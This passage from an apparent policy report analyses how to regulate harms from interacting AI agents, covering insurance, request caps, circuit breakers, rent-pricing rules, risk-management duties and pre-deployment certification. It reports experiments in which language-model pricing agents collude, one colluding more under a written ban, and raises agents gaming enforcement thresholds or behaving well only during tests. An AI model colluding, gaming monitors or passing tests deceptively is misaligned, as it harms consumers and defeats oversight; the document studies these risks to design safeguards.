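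A modest insurance requirement for deployers could still be worthwhile if premiums had to rise with the number of agents or requests. Insurers would then only need to count agents or requests, which is much easier than assessing how much care a deployer takes. In the counterfeit example, such a premium raises the net benefit from 5 to 12, half the gain from a perfect premium, which would raise it to 19.

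Geistfeld objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that victims often have insurance of their own, such as health cover. If strict liability makes companies insure the same injuries again, the public pays twice, the second time through higher prices. The objection counts against compulsory cover when its only purpose is compensation. It is weaker when premiums reduce harm, or when the victims don't buy anything from the deployers.

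A mutual that covered every deployer using a shared service would have the best incentives of any insurer. If losses were shared equally, ten unrestrained agents would cost each member 10. If the mutual required restraint and could check it, each member would pay 4 instead, so all ten would vote for the rule. But a deployer would do better still by staying outside. If the other nine restrained their agents, the total loss would be 10 and the outsider's share only 1. Membership would therefore have to be compulsory, perhaps as a condition of using the service.

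Without inspections, the mutual would only reproduce the equal-shares problem. Deployers of ordinary purchasing agents might accept inspections of their request logs. Inspecting rival sellers would be riskier, because a mutual that examined how all of them set prices could help them collude.

For losses too large for any private insurer, CSIS suggests a federal scheme with layers like those of the Price-Anderson Act, though it acknowledges that the comparison with nuclear power is imperfect. A nuclear accident happens at one reactor, and regulators know where every reactor is, whereas a failing AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies that share no regulator. A government guarantee would create its own moral hazard unless deployers and developers paid for the layers beneath it.

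Insurers can reward only precautions they can verify, and the easiest to verify are simple technical ones, such as a cap on how many requests an agent may send each minute. But if every deployer on a service needs the same cap, the operator or a regulator could impose it directly, without waiting for insurers to agree on a discount.

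## Which limits should be built into agents and markets?

A cap that applies to every agent on a service is a mandatory design constraint. Such a rule can work even when victims never sue and deployers could not pay them. In the counterfeit example, a rule that made the manufacturer check a sample of its agents' reports would bring society a net benefit of 17, the same as under a negligence rule, even if the honest shops recovered no damages. But someone would have to verify that the manufacturer did the checks.

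### Limits on agents and limits on markets

Limits on an agent can cap its requests or spending, let a person switch it off, tie its identity to a company, or make it log every task it hands to another agent. Limits on a market can pause activity when something looks wrong (a circuit breaker), set conditions for entry, or restrict the data that competitors share.

In the overload case, suppose the ordering system can handle 1,000 requests a minute and ten deployers each run one agent. A cap of 100 requests a minute per agent prevents an overload. But if every deployer adds a second agent, the total can reach 2,000 and the system fails, even though every agent obeys its cap. A cap of 100 per deployer would solve this if the operator can tell who owns which agent, but the problem returns if ten more deployers join.

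In general, if *n* agents may each send *c* requests and the system can handle *K*, the cap is safe only if

*n · c ≤ K*

A deployer does not know *n*, so it cannot calculate a safe limit for its own agent. The operator can see the total and divide the 1,000 requests among whoever is using the system. Dividing them this way also avoids waste at quiet times. If only two agents are active, a fixed cap of 100 per agent leaves at least 800 requests a minute unused.

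The pricing case is harder because the harm comes from how sellers respond to one another. To set a ceiling on each agent's price, the regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, which is also the obstacle to an ambient charge.

In the chain case, a log would help investigators find out what happened, but usually only after the customer had lost money. A market could prevent some of these losses by requiring a common message format, so that "deadline" meant the same thing to both companies.

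| Constraint | Overload case | Pricing case | Chain case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request limit per agent | Works until there are too many agents | No effect | Little effect |
| Spending limit per agent | Little effect | No effect | Limits the size of a loss |
| Shut-off switch | Can shorten an outage | Helps only if someone notices the high prices | Can stop an error from spreading |
| Verified identity | Lets the operator limit each deployer | Shows who set each price | Shows which companies took part |
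| Log of every handoff | Shows who sent what | Little effect if agents never communicate | Helps to trace the error afterwards |
| Circuit breaker | Can prevent a collapse, but interrupts service | Little effect | Can stop an error from spreading |
| Entry conditions | Can limit the number of agents | Little effect if each agent is tested alone | Can require a common message format |
| Limits on shared data | No effect | Prevents coordination through private data only | No effect |

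### Automated trading

Financial markets have depended on fast, interacting programs for decades, and regulators there have tried both kinds of limit.

On May 6, 2010, an investor set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's program sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

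At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the original program kept selling until 2:51. If the pause caused the recovery, a limit on the market ended the fall without changing the program that had set it off.

Individual shares had no common safeguard of this kind. Many firms that normally bought and sold shares had safety thresholds in their own programs, and WatersTechnology reports that these led the firms to hold back from trading. So few buyers and sellers remained that some shares traded for less than a penny and others for as much as $100,000. Each threshold protected its own firm, but together they made the crash worse. Stricter thresholds might have driven even more firms out of the market.

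A limit in one part of a connected market can also do harm. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares, but its competitors did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that this mismatch made the disruption worse. If one ordering service pauses, agents may overwhelm another that has no pause rule.

The large seller's share of the blame is still uncertain. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market on the day of the crash.

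### Safeguards inside trading firms

Six months after the crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, 15c3-5. It makes brokers responsible for every order they send to an exchange, including their customers' orders. Brokers must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. A similar rule for AI agents could apply to the companies that connect them to a marketplace, which are easier to supervise than thousands of deployers.

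The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a broker involved in about 10% of US share trading, made a very expensive software mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old program that could no longer tell when it had filled an order. On August 1, 2012, that program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

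Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Employees had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to malfunction in the same way.

Knight lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, and the SEC fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some other traders paid more than they otherwise would have and some paid less.

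Knight bore most of the cost, so it already had a strong reason to be careful. Making it pay for everyone else's losses might not have changed much, because it had overlooked the danger. The case supports mandatory safeguards, but it also shows how they can fail, since Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The SEC found that having a second technician check the new code could have prevented the event.

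The EU's standards for trading firms, known as RTS 6, are more detailed. Since 2018, firms have had to block orders outside set price ranges or above set sizes, limit the number of messages they send, and be able to cancel all their open orders at once. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Companion rules require orders to carry codes that identify the algorithm and the person responsible. Some researchers want similar identity rules for AI agents.

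Britain kept these standards after it left the EU, but they did not prevent a serious error at Citigroup in London in May 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally entered an order for $444 billion and was able to dismiss the warnings. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader canceled the order.

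The safeguards prevented most of the damage, though no exchange could have absorbed the full order anyway. But RTS 6 largely lets firms choose their own thresholds, and a firm that considers only its own losses will tend to set them too high. A deployer that chose its own agent's spending limit would tend to set it too high for the same reason.

### Do circuit breakers make a rush worse?

Since 2013, US exchanges have used limit-up limit-down bands for individual shares. For most large companies, the price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. The bands are wider for other shares and near the close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

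The bands make trades at a penny or $100,000 very unlikely, but they can disrupt connected markets. On August 24, 2015, they caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the 471 were funds that hold other companies' shares, and traders had trouble valuing a fund when some of its holdings were not trading.

The US also has a circuit breaker for the whole market, which halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that market-wide breakers stopped trading only once between 1988 and early 2020, and then four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

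China introduced a tighter circuit breaker in January 2016. A fall of 5% halted trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on January 4 and again on January 7, when it closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that night. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to steady the market and slowed its adjustment to new information.

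A possible reason is the magnet effect, in which a price moves faster toward a limit as it gets closer. Investors who expect a halt sell while they still can, which makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compared model markets with and without a breaker and found that the breaker had this effect. In E-mini data from 2013 to 2020, it found that trading and volatility increased as the market neared the limit, as the model predicted.

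The real-world evidence is weaker than the model's, because markets tend to be volatile during large falls whether or not they have a circuit breaker. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied stocks with their own upper price limits. On one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the whole market was close to its circuit breaker. This suggests that overlapping limits can reinforce one another, but the sample included only a few stocks.

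Hui Chen told Vereckey that a circuit breaker's limit should be wide relative to a market's normal swings, and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices. He saw no obvious signs of disorder before the halts in March 2020. According to *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, halting trade when volatility is high, rather than when the price reaches a certain level, also reduces the magnet effect in theory.

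An ordering service could create a similar rush by announcing that it will reject all orders once it reaches 95% of capacity. Agents that saw it approaching that point would have reason to order early. Guaranteeing each deployer a share of the capacity would avoid this, because that share would still be available later.

### Rules for shared pricing software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to weaken competition. Fortune (2025) reports that RealPage's attorney says the company's past use of such data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

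The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) is unusually specific about how rent-recommendation software must be designed. When recommending a rent, the software may not use private data from other owners' properties, with a narrow exception for buildings that lack their own history. Private data used to train the software must be at least a year old and must not come from active leases. Any limit on how far a recommended rent can move in a day must be the same for increases and decreases. Landlords must be free to reject the recommendations, and a court-appointed monitor will check compliance.

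A judge approved the settlement in 2026, according to WSOC-TV. It carries no financial penalty (Real Estate News, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025), so it changes future conduct without making anyone pay for past harm. Renters had to seek compensation separately, and an October 2026 court filing showed approval of class-action settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026).

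California's AB 325 also began as a limit on data. An early draft would have banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' private data, but legislators removed the ban, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). The final law still requires a conspiracy or coercion, but it covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data, public or private (GovBuddy, *AB 325*, 2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes a legislative analysis saying that companies with their own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected."

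New York went further and restricted landlords' use of rent-setting software. A federal judge temporarily blocked part of the law after RealPage argued that it violated free speech, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state has asked the judge to reconsider. If RealPage ultimately wins, other American laws that restrict what software may recommend could be vulnerable too.

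Even a stronger ban on sharing private data would not prevent high prices in the pricing case. The agents in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues saw only prices that any competitor could see. A ban on using public prices would go further, but it would also stop a shop from responding to a competitor's discount.

Another option is to make sellers hold their prices for longer, so that a seller that cuts its price can win customers before the others respond. In Lee's markets, each seller earned 0.20 per period at the monopoly price, and one that undercut the others could earn 0.34 until they responded. If the others respond after one period with a price war that lowers profits to 0.08, the seller gains 0.14 and then loses 0.12 in each period of the war, so two periods of war make the cut unprofitable.

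If every price must last ten periods, the seller gains 1.4 before the others can react, but each round of the price war also lasts ten periods and costs it 1.2, so two rounds are still enough to wipe out the gain. The rule therefore helps only if sellers care much less about later profits. Calvano and colleagues' programs priced almost competitively in that situation, but Fish and colleagues' language-model agents hardly changed their prices when told to prefer earlier profit.

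### Enforcing rules in simulated markets

*Institutional AI* instead tested fining agents for patterns that suggested collusion. Two agents repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to sell, and could collude by each taking over the market for one. The researchers used three language models, alone and in mixed pairs, and ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions.

In the first condition, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions prohibited it. In the third, a simple program checked for signs of collusion, such as one seller dominating a product. It could issue warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspend a seller from the market. Agents could recover good standing by competing again.

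| Condition | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% | 76,711 |
| Enforced rules | 1.8 | 6% | 66,815 |

The written ban barely reduced collusion, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with the ban than with no rules. The enforced rules reduced collusion for every model and pair, but they required frequent intervention, with 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs.

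The economics is the same as for any penalty. If *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* its size and *Δπ* the extra profit from breaking the rule, the penalty deters when

*p · S ≥ Δπ*

In the ten-deployer example, breaking a rule that required restraint would save a deployer 4. If inspectors caught one offender in five, the fine would have to be at least 20 to offset that saving on average. As with fault-based shares, nobody would have to trace the harm.

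The result is promising, but it probably overstates how well enforcement would protect buyers. The study measured collusion by market shares and specialization, which were also among the signs that triggered fines, so agents might have learned to avoid those signs without competing much harder. Profit fell by 16%, but some of that drop came from the fines. The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and that they tested only markets with two sellers.

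*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes a much broader set of market rules but does not test them. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have an identity tied to a verified legal owner. A tamper-proof log would record transactions and decisions. Circuit breakers would first slow or charge the busiest agents and pause the whole market only if necessary, which might weaken the magnet effect. Agents might also have to deposit money before taking on risky tasks, and would lose it if they acted maliciously or negligently.

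Some of these rules would put a price on harm instead of banning it. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive material makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues propose charging the agent a fee that rises with the amount of repetition. This is Pigou's solution to factory smoke, and it is possible here because each entry can be traced to the agent that added it.

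The proposals suit a closed marketplace with one operator, but are harder to apply when agents meet by email or on the open web, where nobody controls entry or sees every message. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that an agent market is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but that each connection to that world can also let harm spread beyond the market.

### The costs of fixed rules

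A uniform rule requires restraint even from deployers for whom it costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose that in the ten-deployer example, restraint costs five deployers 2 each and the other five 12 each, while each unrestrained agent still causes 10 in harm. If the law requires restraint from everyone, the total cost is 70. If it instead charges each deployer 10 for an unrestrained agent, only the first five choose restraint, and the total cost is 60. But the charge, like the rule, requires knowing which agents are restrained. Either is much better than doing nothing, which costs 100.

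Pollution law shows how expensive uniform rules can become. In 1971, US regulators limited the sulfur dioxide that new coal-fired power plants could emit for each unit of heat. Plants could comply by burning low-sulfur coal. Under a 1977 law, regulators also required new plants to remove a fixed percentage of the sulfur, so even plants burning low-sulfur coal needed expensive equipment called scrubbers. Existing plants were mostly exempt, which gave their owners a reason to keep them running.

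A rule for AI agents could make the same mistakes if it required a particular safety product or exempted agents already in use. Vague rules cause problems too. Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, argue that a patchwork of unclear state laws leaves companies unsure how to avoid penalties. This supports making limits precise and consistent as much as it supports having fewer limits.

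Most limits on agents also don't limit the activity level. In the counterfeit example, the manufacturer that must check a sample still runs one agent too many, as it does under negligence. US car standards likewise limit the pollution from each mile but not the number of miles, and Americans now drive almost three times as far as in 1970. The air is much cleaner anyway, because new cars emit about 99% less of the most common pollutants. But a cap that only halved each agent's requests wouldn't reduce the total if the number of agents doubled.

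Car standards also show that rules can reduce harm when victims cannot tell who caused it, which counters the complaint that rules are a crude substitute for liability. Smog forms when pollution from many vehicles and factories reacts in sunlight, so a person with asthma cannot identify the driver responsible. Regulators could still reduce smog because they could test the cars.

A limit on the market as a whole can control total activity while allowing for differences between deployers. In 1990, Congress capped total sulfur dioxide from power plants at roughly half the 1980 level and let plants trade permits, so plants that could cut pollution cheaply made more of the cuts. An ordering service could similarly cap total requests at 1,000 a minute and sell shares of that capacity. A deployer that added agents would have to buy more, and one with little need for speed could sell its share. The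 pricing case has no comparable quantity to cap, since the regulator wants more competition rather than less activity.

Fixed rules also go out of date. American regulators have changed the market-wide breaker's index, thresholds and halt length several times since 1988, even though stock markets change more slowly than AI. A statute that allowed 100 requests a minute could waste capacity as soon as the supplier bought more servers. The operator could adjust its own limit the same day, so legislators might do better to require a working limit and let the operator choose the number. But an operator that loses little when its system fails may choose badly, as Citigroup and Knight did with their own controls.

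## Does a duty to manage risk work?

A rule that requires each deployer to have a working limit on its agents' requests, but lets it choose the number, is close to a compliance-by-design duty. Such a duty would require each deployer to find out whether its agents could disrupt the systems they use, take reasonable steps to prevent that, check that the steps work and keep records. It is harder to enforce than a fixed cap on requests, because an inspector has to judge whether the deployer's choices were good enough.

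### From inventory to incident report

Suppose a supermarket chain runs 200 agents that order stock from its suppliers. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes in detail what managing the risks of these agents would involve.

The chain first has to find its agents. IMDA recommends giving each one its own identity, tying it to a person or department, and keeping a central register of what every agent is allowed to do. Finding them all may be hard. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that most organizations already contain agents that nobody approved, often without their directors' knowledge.

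The chain then assesses how likely each agent is to go wrong and how bad the result would be. An agent that drafts orders for an employee to send poses little risk. One that places binding orders with fifty suppliers poses more, because it acts alone, connects to other companies' systems and cannot easily undo what it has done. IMDA specifically warns that agents can overwhelm such systems with requests.

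The next step is to limit what agents can do. IMDA prefers limits built into software to written instructions, so the chain should remove an agent's access to a tool rather than tell the agent not to use it. In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos sorted its own IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically check the work. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and is not allowed to handle the rest.

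The chain tests the agents separately and together before they go live, then introduces them gradually. Employees approve the riskiest steps, and software raises an alert when an agent behaves oddly. IMDA suggests tracking how often the human reviewers reject an agent's proposals, because a very low rate may mean the reviewers have stopped reading them. When something goes wrong, the chain stops the agent, investigates and reports the incident to whoever needs to know. The chain may have to repeat the assessment when there is a new model version or tool.

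Some risk will remain after these measures, and IMDA lets each organization decide whether it is tolerable. That works if the organization bears the risk itself. But a chain that orders from an overloaded system may find an outage tolerable when most of the loss falls on other people, and it has little reason to ask whether 200 agents are too many.

### Where the duty is law

Singapore's government launched the framework as guidance on January 22, 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from its digital ministry. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* confirms that compliance is voluntary, though companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in February, in *International AI Safety Report*, that most other efforts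 to manage AI risk were also voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were turning them into legal requirements.

The EU's AI Act imposes a duty to manage risk for systems that it classes as high-risk. Their developers, which the Act calls providers, must run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use, design the system so that people can oversee it, and report serious incidents. *Article 26* gives deployers a shorter list of duties. They must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using it. A large company that ignores these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or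 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duty to report serious incidents formally took effect in August 2026, but it seems to cover nothing until the rules on what counts as high-risk also apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on draft reporting guidance, which Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed as a draft after the postponement.

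| Duty | Who owes it | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Yes | August 2, 2025 |
| EU: high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Developers and deployers | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| EU: safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | Developers and deployers | Yes | August 2, 2028 |
| Singapore: framework for AI agents | Deployers | No | January 22, 2026 |
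| California (SB 53): reports of critical safety incidents | Developers of the most powerful models | Yes | January 1, 2026 |

Even in 2028, the EU duties will not apply to most of the agents in the three cases. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that sets prices for life and health insurance, but not software that sets prices for groceries or places orders with suppliers.

The postponement also creates a gap for listed agents. If a developer lawfully sells one copy of a hiring agent before the start date, it can keep selling that agent afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A deployer could then go from 10 copies to 1,000 without taking on the new duties for any of them. Like the exemption for old power plants, this would give owners a reason to keep using existing versions. But developers update AI agents much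 more often than utilities rebuild power plants, so the exception may not last long for most products.

### Paying for honesty

The United States has no general duty of this kind, but the federal government has been trying to get AI companies to disclose incidents. In October 2026, a White House task force warned developers that they must report and resolve security incidents or face unspecified consequences. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reports that in November the task force instead advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months, because fear of enforcement was discouraging companies from sharing information.

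Both approaches can work in principle. Suppose a deployer discovers that its agents have done $100,000 of harm that nobody has traced to it. If it reports the harm, it owes $100,000. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out and it owes the same amount, so silence costs it only $20,000 on average. Let *L* be what a company owes after reporting, *F* what it owes if it is caught hiding an incident, and *q* the chance of being caught. It reports only if

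*L ≤ q · F*

The government can therefore raise the penalty for hiding this incident to $500,000, or cut the bill for reporting it to $20,000. The second option barely changes the deployer's reason to be careful, because it already expected to pay only $20,000, and the regulator learns what happened. Under full immunity, by contrast, a deployer that reported the incident would pay nothing for the harm.

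Aviation takes a middle course. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule would make sense for agents, with protection for those who report near misses and ordinary liability for harm. The November advice concerns action by regulators, so a company that mainly fears lawsuits from victims may still choose not to report.

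### Agents that obey the law

A company that may choose how it manages risk could build agents that refuse to break the law. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose such agents in *Law-Following AI* (2025). The agents would decline an illegal task even if their deployer ordered it, as a conscientious employee would.

Agents have no legal duties today, so someone has to define what counts as an agent breaking the law. The Institute for Law & AI compares two definitions. Under the first, an agent breaks the law if a human who did the same thing would break it. This requires little new legislation and is close to the test in Weil's Rhode Island bill. Under the second, legislators would give agents legal duties but no rights. The Institute prefers the second in some cases, partly because judges and juries may struggle to imagine a human doing what agents can do, such as copying themselves and delegating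 work to the copies.

The difference matters a lot for emergent harm. An agent that obeyed today's law would refuse to join a cartel, but it could still match its rivals' prices, or send a reasonable number of orders to a service that was about to fail, because neither is illegal for a human. Legislators could write a new duty for agents alone, such as slowing down whenever a shared service signals that it is close to capacity. The first definition could not cover such a duty, because a human cannot break a law that applies only to agents. The internet already depends on a similar convention. After a series of network collapses in 1986, engineers changed the software that sends data so that it slows down when the network shows signs of congestion.

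It is less clear how to make agents obey. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, a written ban on collusion made little difference. Training an agent to obey may work better than instructing it, but the experiment did not test that. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a check outside the agent. Each agent would belong to a registered person or company, and software would compare its actions with machine-readable legal rules in real time. The check would not cover agents whose owners stayed outside the system.

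### The record of older duties

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explain that a government can regulate how a company plans, what it does, or what it outputs. A request cap is an example of the second approach, and a pollution charge is an example of the third. They argue that regulating planning makes most sense when companies differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all and the government cannot easily measure each company's output. Both conditions seem to hold for deployers of AI agents.

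The theory also assumes that companies know more about their own risks than the government does, and that they have some reason to act on that knowledge. Where a company's interests conflict with the public's, the government has to check the company's plans more closely. For emergent harm, the first assumption is doubtful in all three cases, and the second fails in the pricing case because sellers profit from the harm.

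The best evidence comes from laws on toxic chemicals. By the 1990s, 14 American states had laws that made factories study how they used these chemicals and plan how to use or release less. Most of these laws did not require factories to carry out their plans. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 factories and estimated that the laws reduced releases by roughly 30%. The effect lasted about six years.

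This is impressive for a rule that mostly required planning. A likely explanation is that managers who looked for waste found ways to save money on chemicals, and the effect faded once they had made the easy savings. However, the figures come from the factories' own reports. In a later study, Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might have come from plants that fell below the reporting threshold and stopped reporting.

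Data protection by design has a weaker record. Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required companies to build privacy into their systems and make it the default. Facebook's tools for finding friends still let outsiders match phone numbers to accounts with automated searches, and data on more than 500 million people ended up online. In 2022, three years after the period it investigated, Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €265 million for breaking this duty.

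Many smaller failures never led to a fine. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) found that only 11.8% of the consent pop-ups it examined on popular British websites met minimal legal requirements. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the law took effect, but that the reduction had disappeared by the end of 2018. Neither study separates the effect of the design duty from that of the rest of the law, but the second, like Bennear's, found an early improvement that did not last.

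### Paperwork

In the ten-deployer example, suppose the law requires each deployer to write a risk assessment, which costs $1,000 a year. As before, restraining an agent costs $4,000 a year and prevents $10,000 a year in losses to outsiders.

| What the deployers do | Paperwork | Restraint | Loss to outsiders | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Write assessments | 10 | 0 | 100 | 110 |
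| Write assessments and act on them | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 |

If inspectors check only that the documents exist, every deployer chooses the middle row, and the law makes society worse off. Deployers learn from writing their assessments that restraint would cost them 4 and benefit somebody else, whereas the chemical plants discovered savings. The duty works only if inspectors also check what the agents do and fine deployers that ignore their own findings, or if a court can use the assessments against those deployers.

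Employees often know when a company's risk management exists only on paper. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since its program began in 2012, even though securities trading is closely regulated. The institute supports a Senate bill that would protect employees who report serious dangers from AI, even when their employer has broken no law. That protection would suit emergent harm, which often involves no violation.

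A duty to manage risk is more likely to work when the harm arises within one deployer's team of agents. A hospital that had to test its whole team of sepsis agents would probably find the problem, and could fix it at very little cost by adding a safety lead and written requirements.

### Risk between systems

When the danger comes from different deployers' agents interacting, even an honest assessment can miss it. If a service copes with five unrestrained agents but fails at the sixth, each deployer can test its own agent and correctly record that nothing went wrong. IMDA warns that pricing agents from different organizations might settle on high prices together, and that companies will struggle to predict such outcomes when they cannot inspect one another's systems.

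A cautious company can keep its agents away from other agents. The drug maker MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, confines the agents in its software suppliers' products to those products by default, because suppliers may not have thoroughly tested what happens when agents act across platforms. This could prevent some harm in the chain case, but not harm that arises through prices, which agents can read without dealing with each other.

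Companies could also pool their records. If an ordering system slowed down every Monday morning, each deployer would see a few late orders. None would have anything to report under the AI Act, which defines a serious incident by results such as death, serious damage to property or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But someone who compared ten companies' records could see that the delays coincided. A shared database would therefore need to accept minor incidents, with their times and the rough number of agents involved. The European Commission (2025) wants the EU's reports to fit with the OECD's incident monitor, which would at least make them easier to combine.

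Pooling helps much less in the pricing case because no deployer notices an incident. Its monitoring shows healthy profits.

The developer of a widely used model may see more than any deployer, since many companies' agents run on its servers. The AI Act already requires developers of high-risk systems to analyze, where relevant, how those systems interact with other AI systems as part of monitoring them after sale. The European Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring by September 2, 2027, and could use it to explain what the analysis should contain. But if sellers in a market use several different models, each developer would still see only part of that market.

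Joint testing deals with the problem most directly. The deployers, or someone they trust, would run all their agents in a copy of the market before using them in the real one. Choosing what to test is difficult because there are so many possible combinations. Lee covered 11 of the 35 ways four sellers can choose among four models. With ten sellers there are 286 ways, and if each seller also picks one of five sets of instructions, there are about 20 million. Testers would have to concentrate on the most likely combinations and repeat the work whenever a popular model changed.

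A test also gives nobody a reason to act on the result, and it does not settle which deployers should hold back. A duty that applies to each company separately cannot make that company's rivals hand over their agents for testing. A regulator or the market's operator could make them do so by refusing entry to any agent that had not taken part in the tests.

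## Can agents be certified before deployment?

Ex ante certification bars every deployer in a market from using an agent until a regulator or an independent body approves it. An operator that refuses untested agents already does this on a small scale. Certification makes deployers spend money on safety before they can use an agent, whereas liability makes them pay for carelessness only after someone gets hurt, and often not even then.

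### No approval, no market

Suppose each agent in the ten-deployer example earns its deployer 15 a year (in thousands of dollars) before spending on restraint. Restraint costs 4. If the law lets only restrained agents run, a deployer earns 11 with restraint and nothing without it. It therefore restrains its agent whatever the other nine do, even if nobody could trace the harm and the deployer has no assets to pay damages. An agent that earned only 3 would stay off the service, which is the right result because it earns less than restraint costs.

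Since a deployer's whole income from the agent is at stake, even a poor test can work. Let *b* be what the agent earns, *c* the cost of care and *t* the chance that a careless agent passes anyway. The deployer takes care if

*(1 − t) · b ≥ c*

In the example, the test has to catch only 27% of unrestrained agents. But if a deployer may take the test three times, each test has to catch 64%. If the deployer can add restraint after failing and reapply the next day, it loses almost nothing by failing, so it will submit the unrestrained agent first. A fee or a waiting period after each failure would restore the incentive to restrain the agent before testing it.

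Unlike strict liability, certification gives a deployer no incentive to reduce harm further once its agent passes the test. The deployer may even gain from an agent that behaves well only during the test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognize an emissions test and change how the engine ran. Certifying a type of agent also doesn't limit how many copies a deployer runs.

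How well certification works depends heavily on who gives the approval. A regulator that reviews each product itself, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new drugs, has no client to please. But it may have few experts, and the public is more likely to blame it for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a useful one. Governments can instead require approval from a private certifier, as the EU does for many medical devices. Private certifiers can hire staff as demand grows, but they have an incentive to be lenient because the companies they judge are their customers.

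Companies can deploy agents without voluntary certification, so it works only if buyers prefer certified products. A bank might pay more for a customer-service agent certified not to reveal account details. But the outsiders in the overload case buy nothing from the deployers, and a seller has little reason to want a pricing agent certified to keep prices low. Voluntary certification can still become compulsory in practice if a marketplace or ordering service requires it.

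### Two agents that each pass

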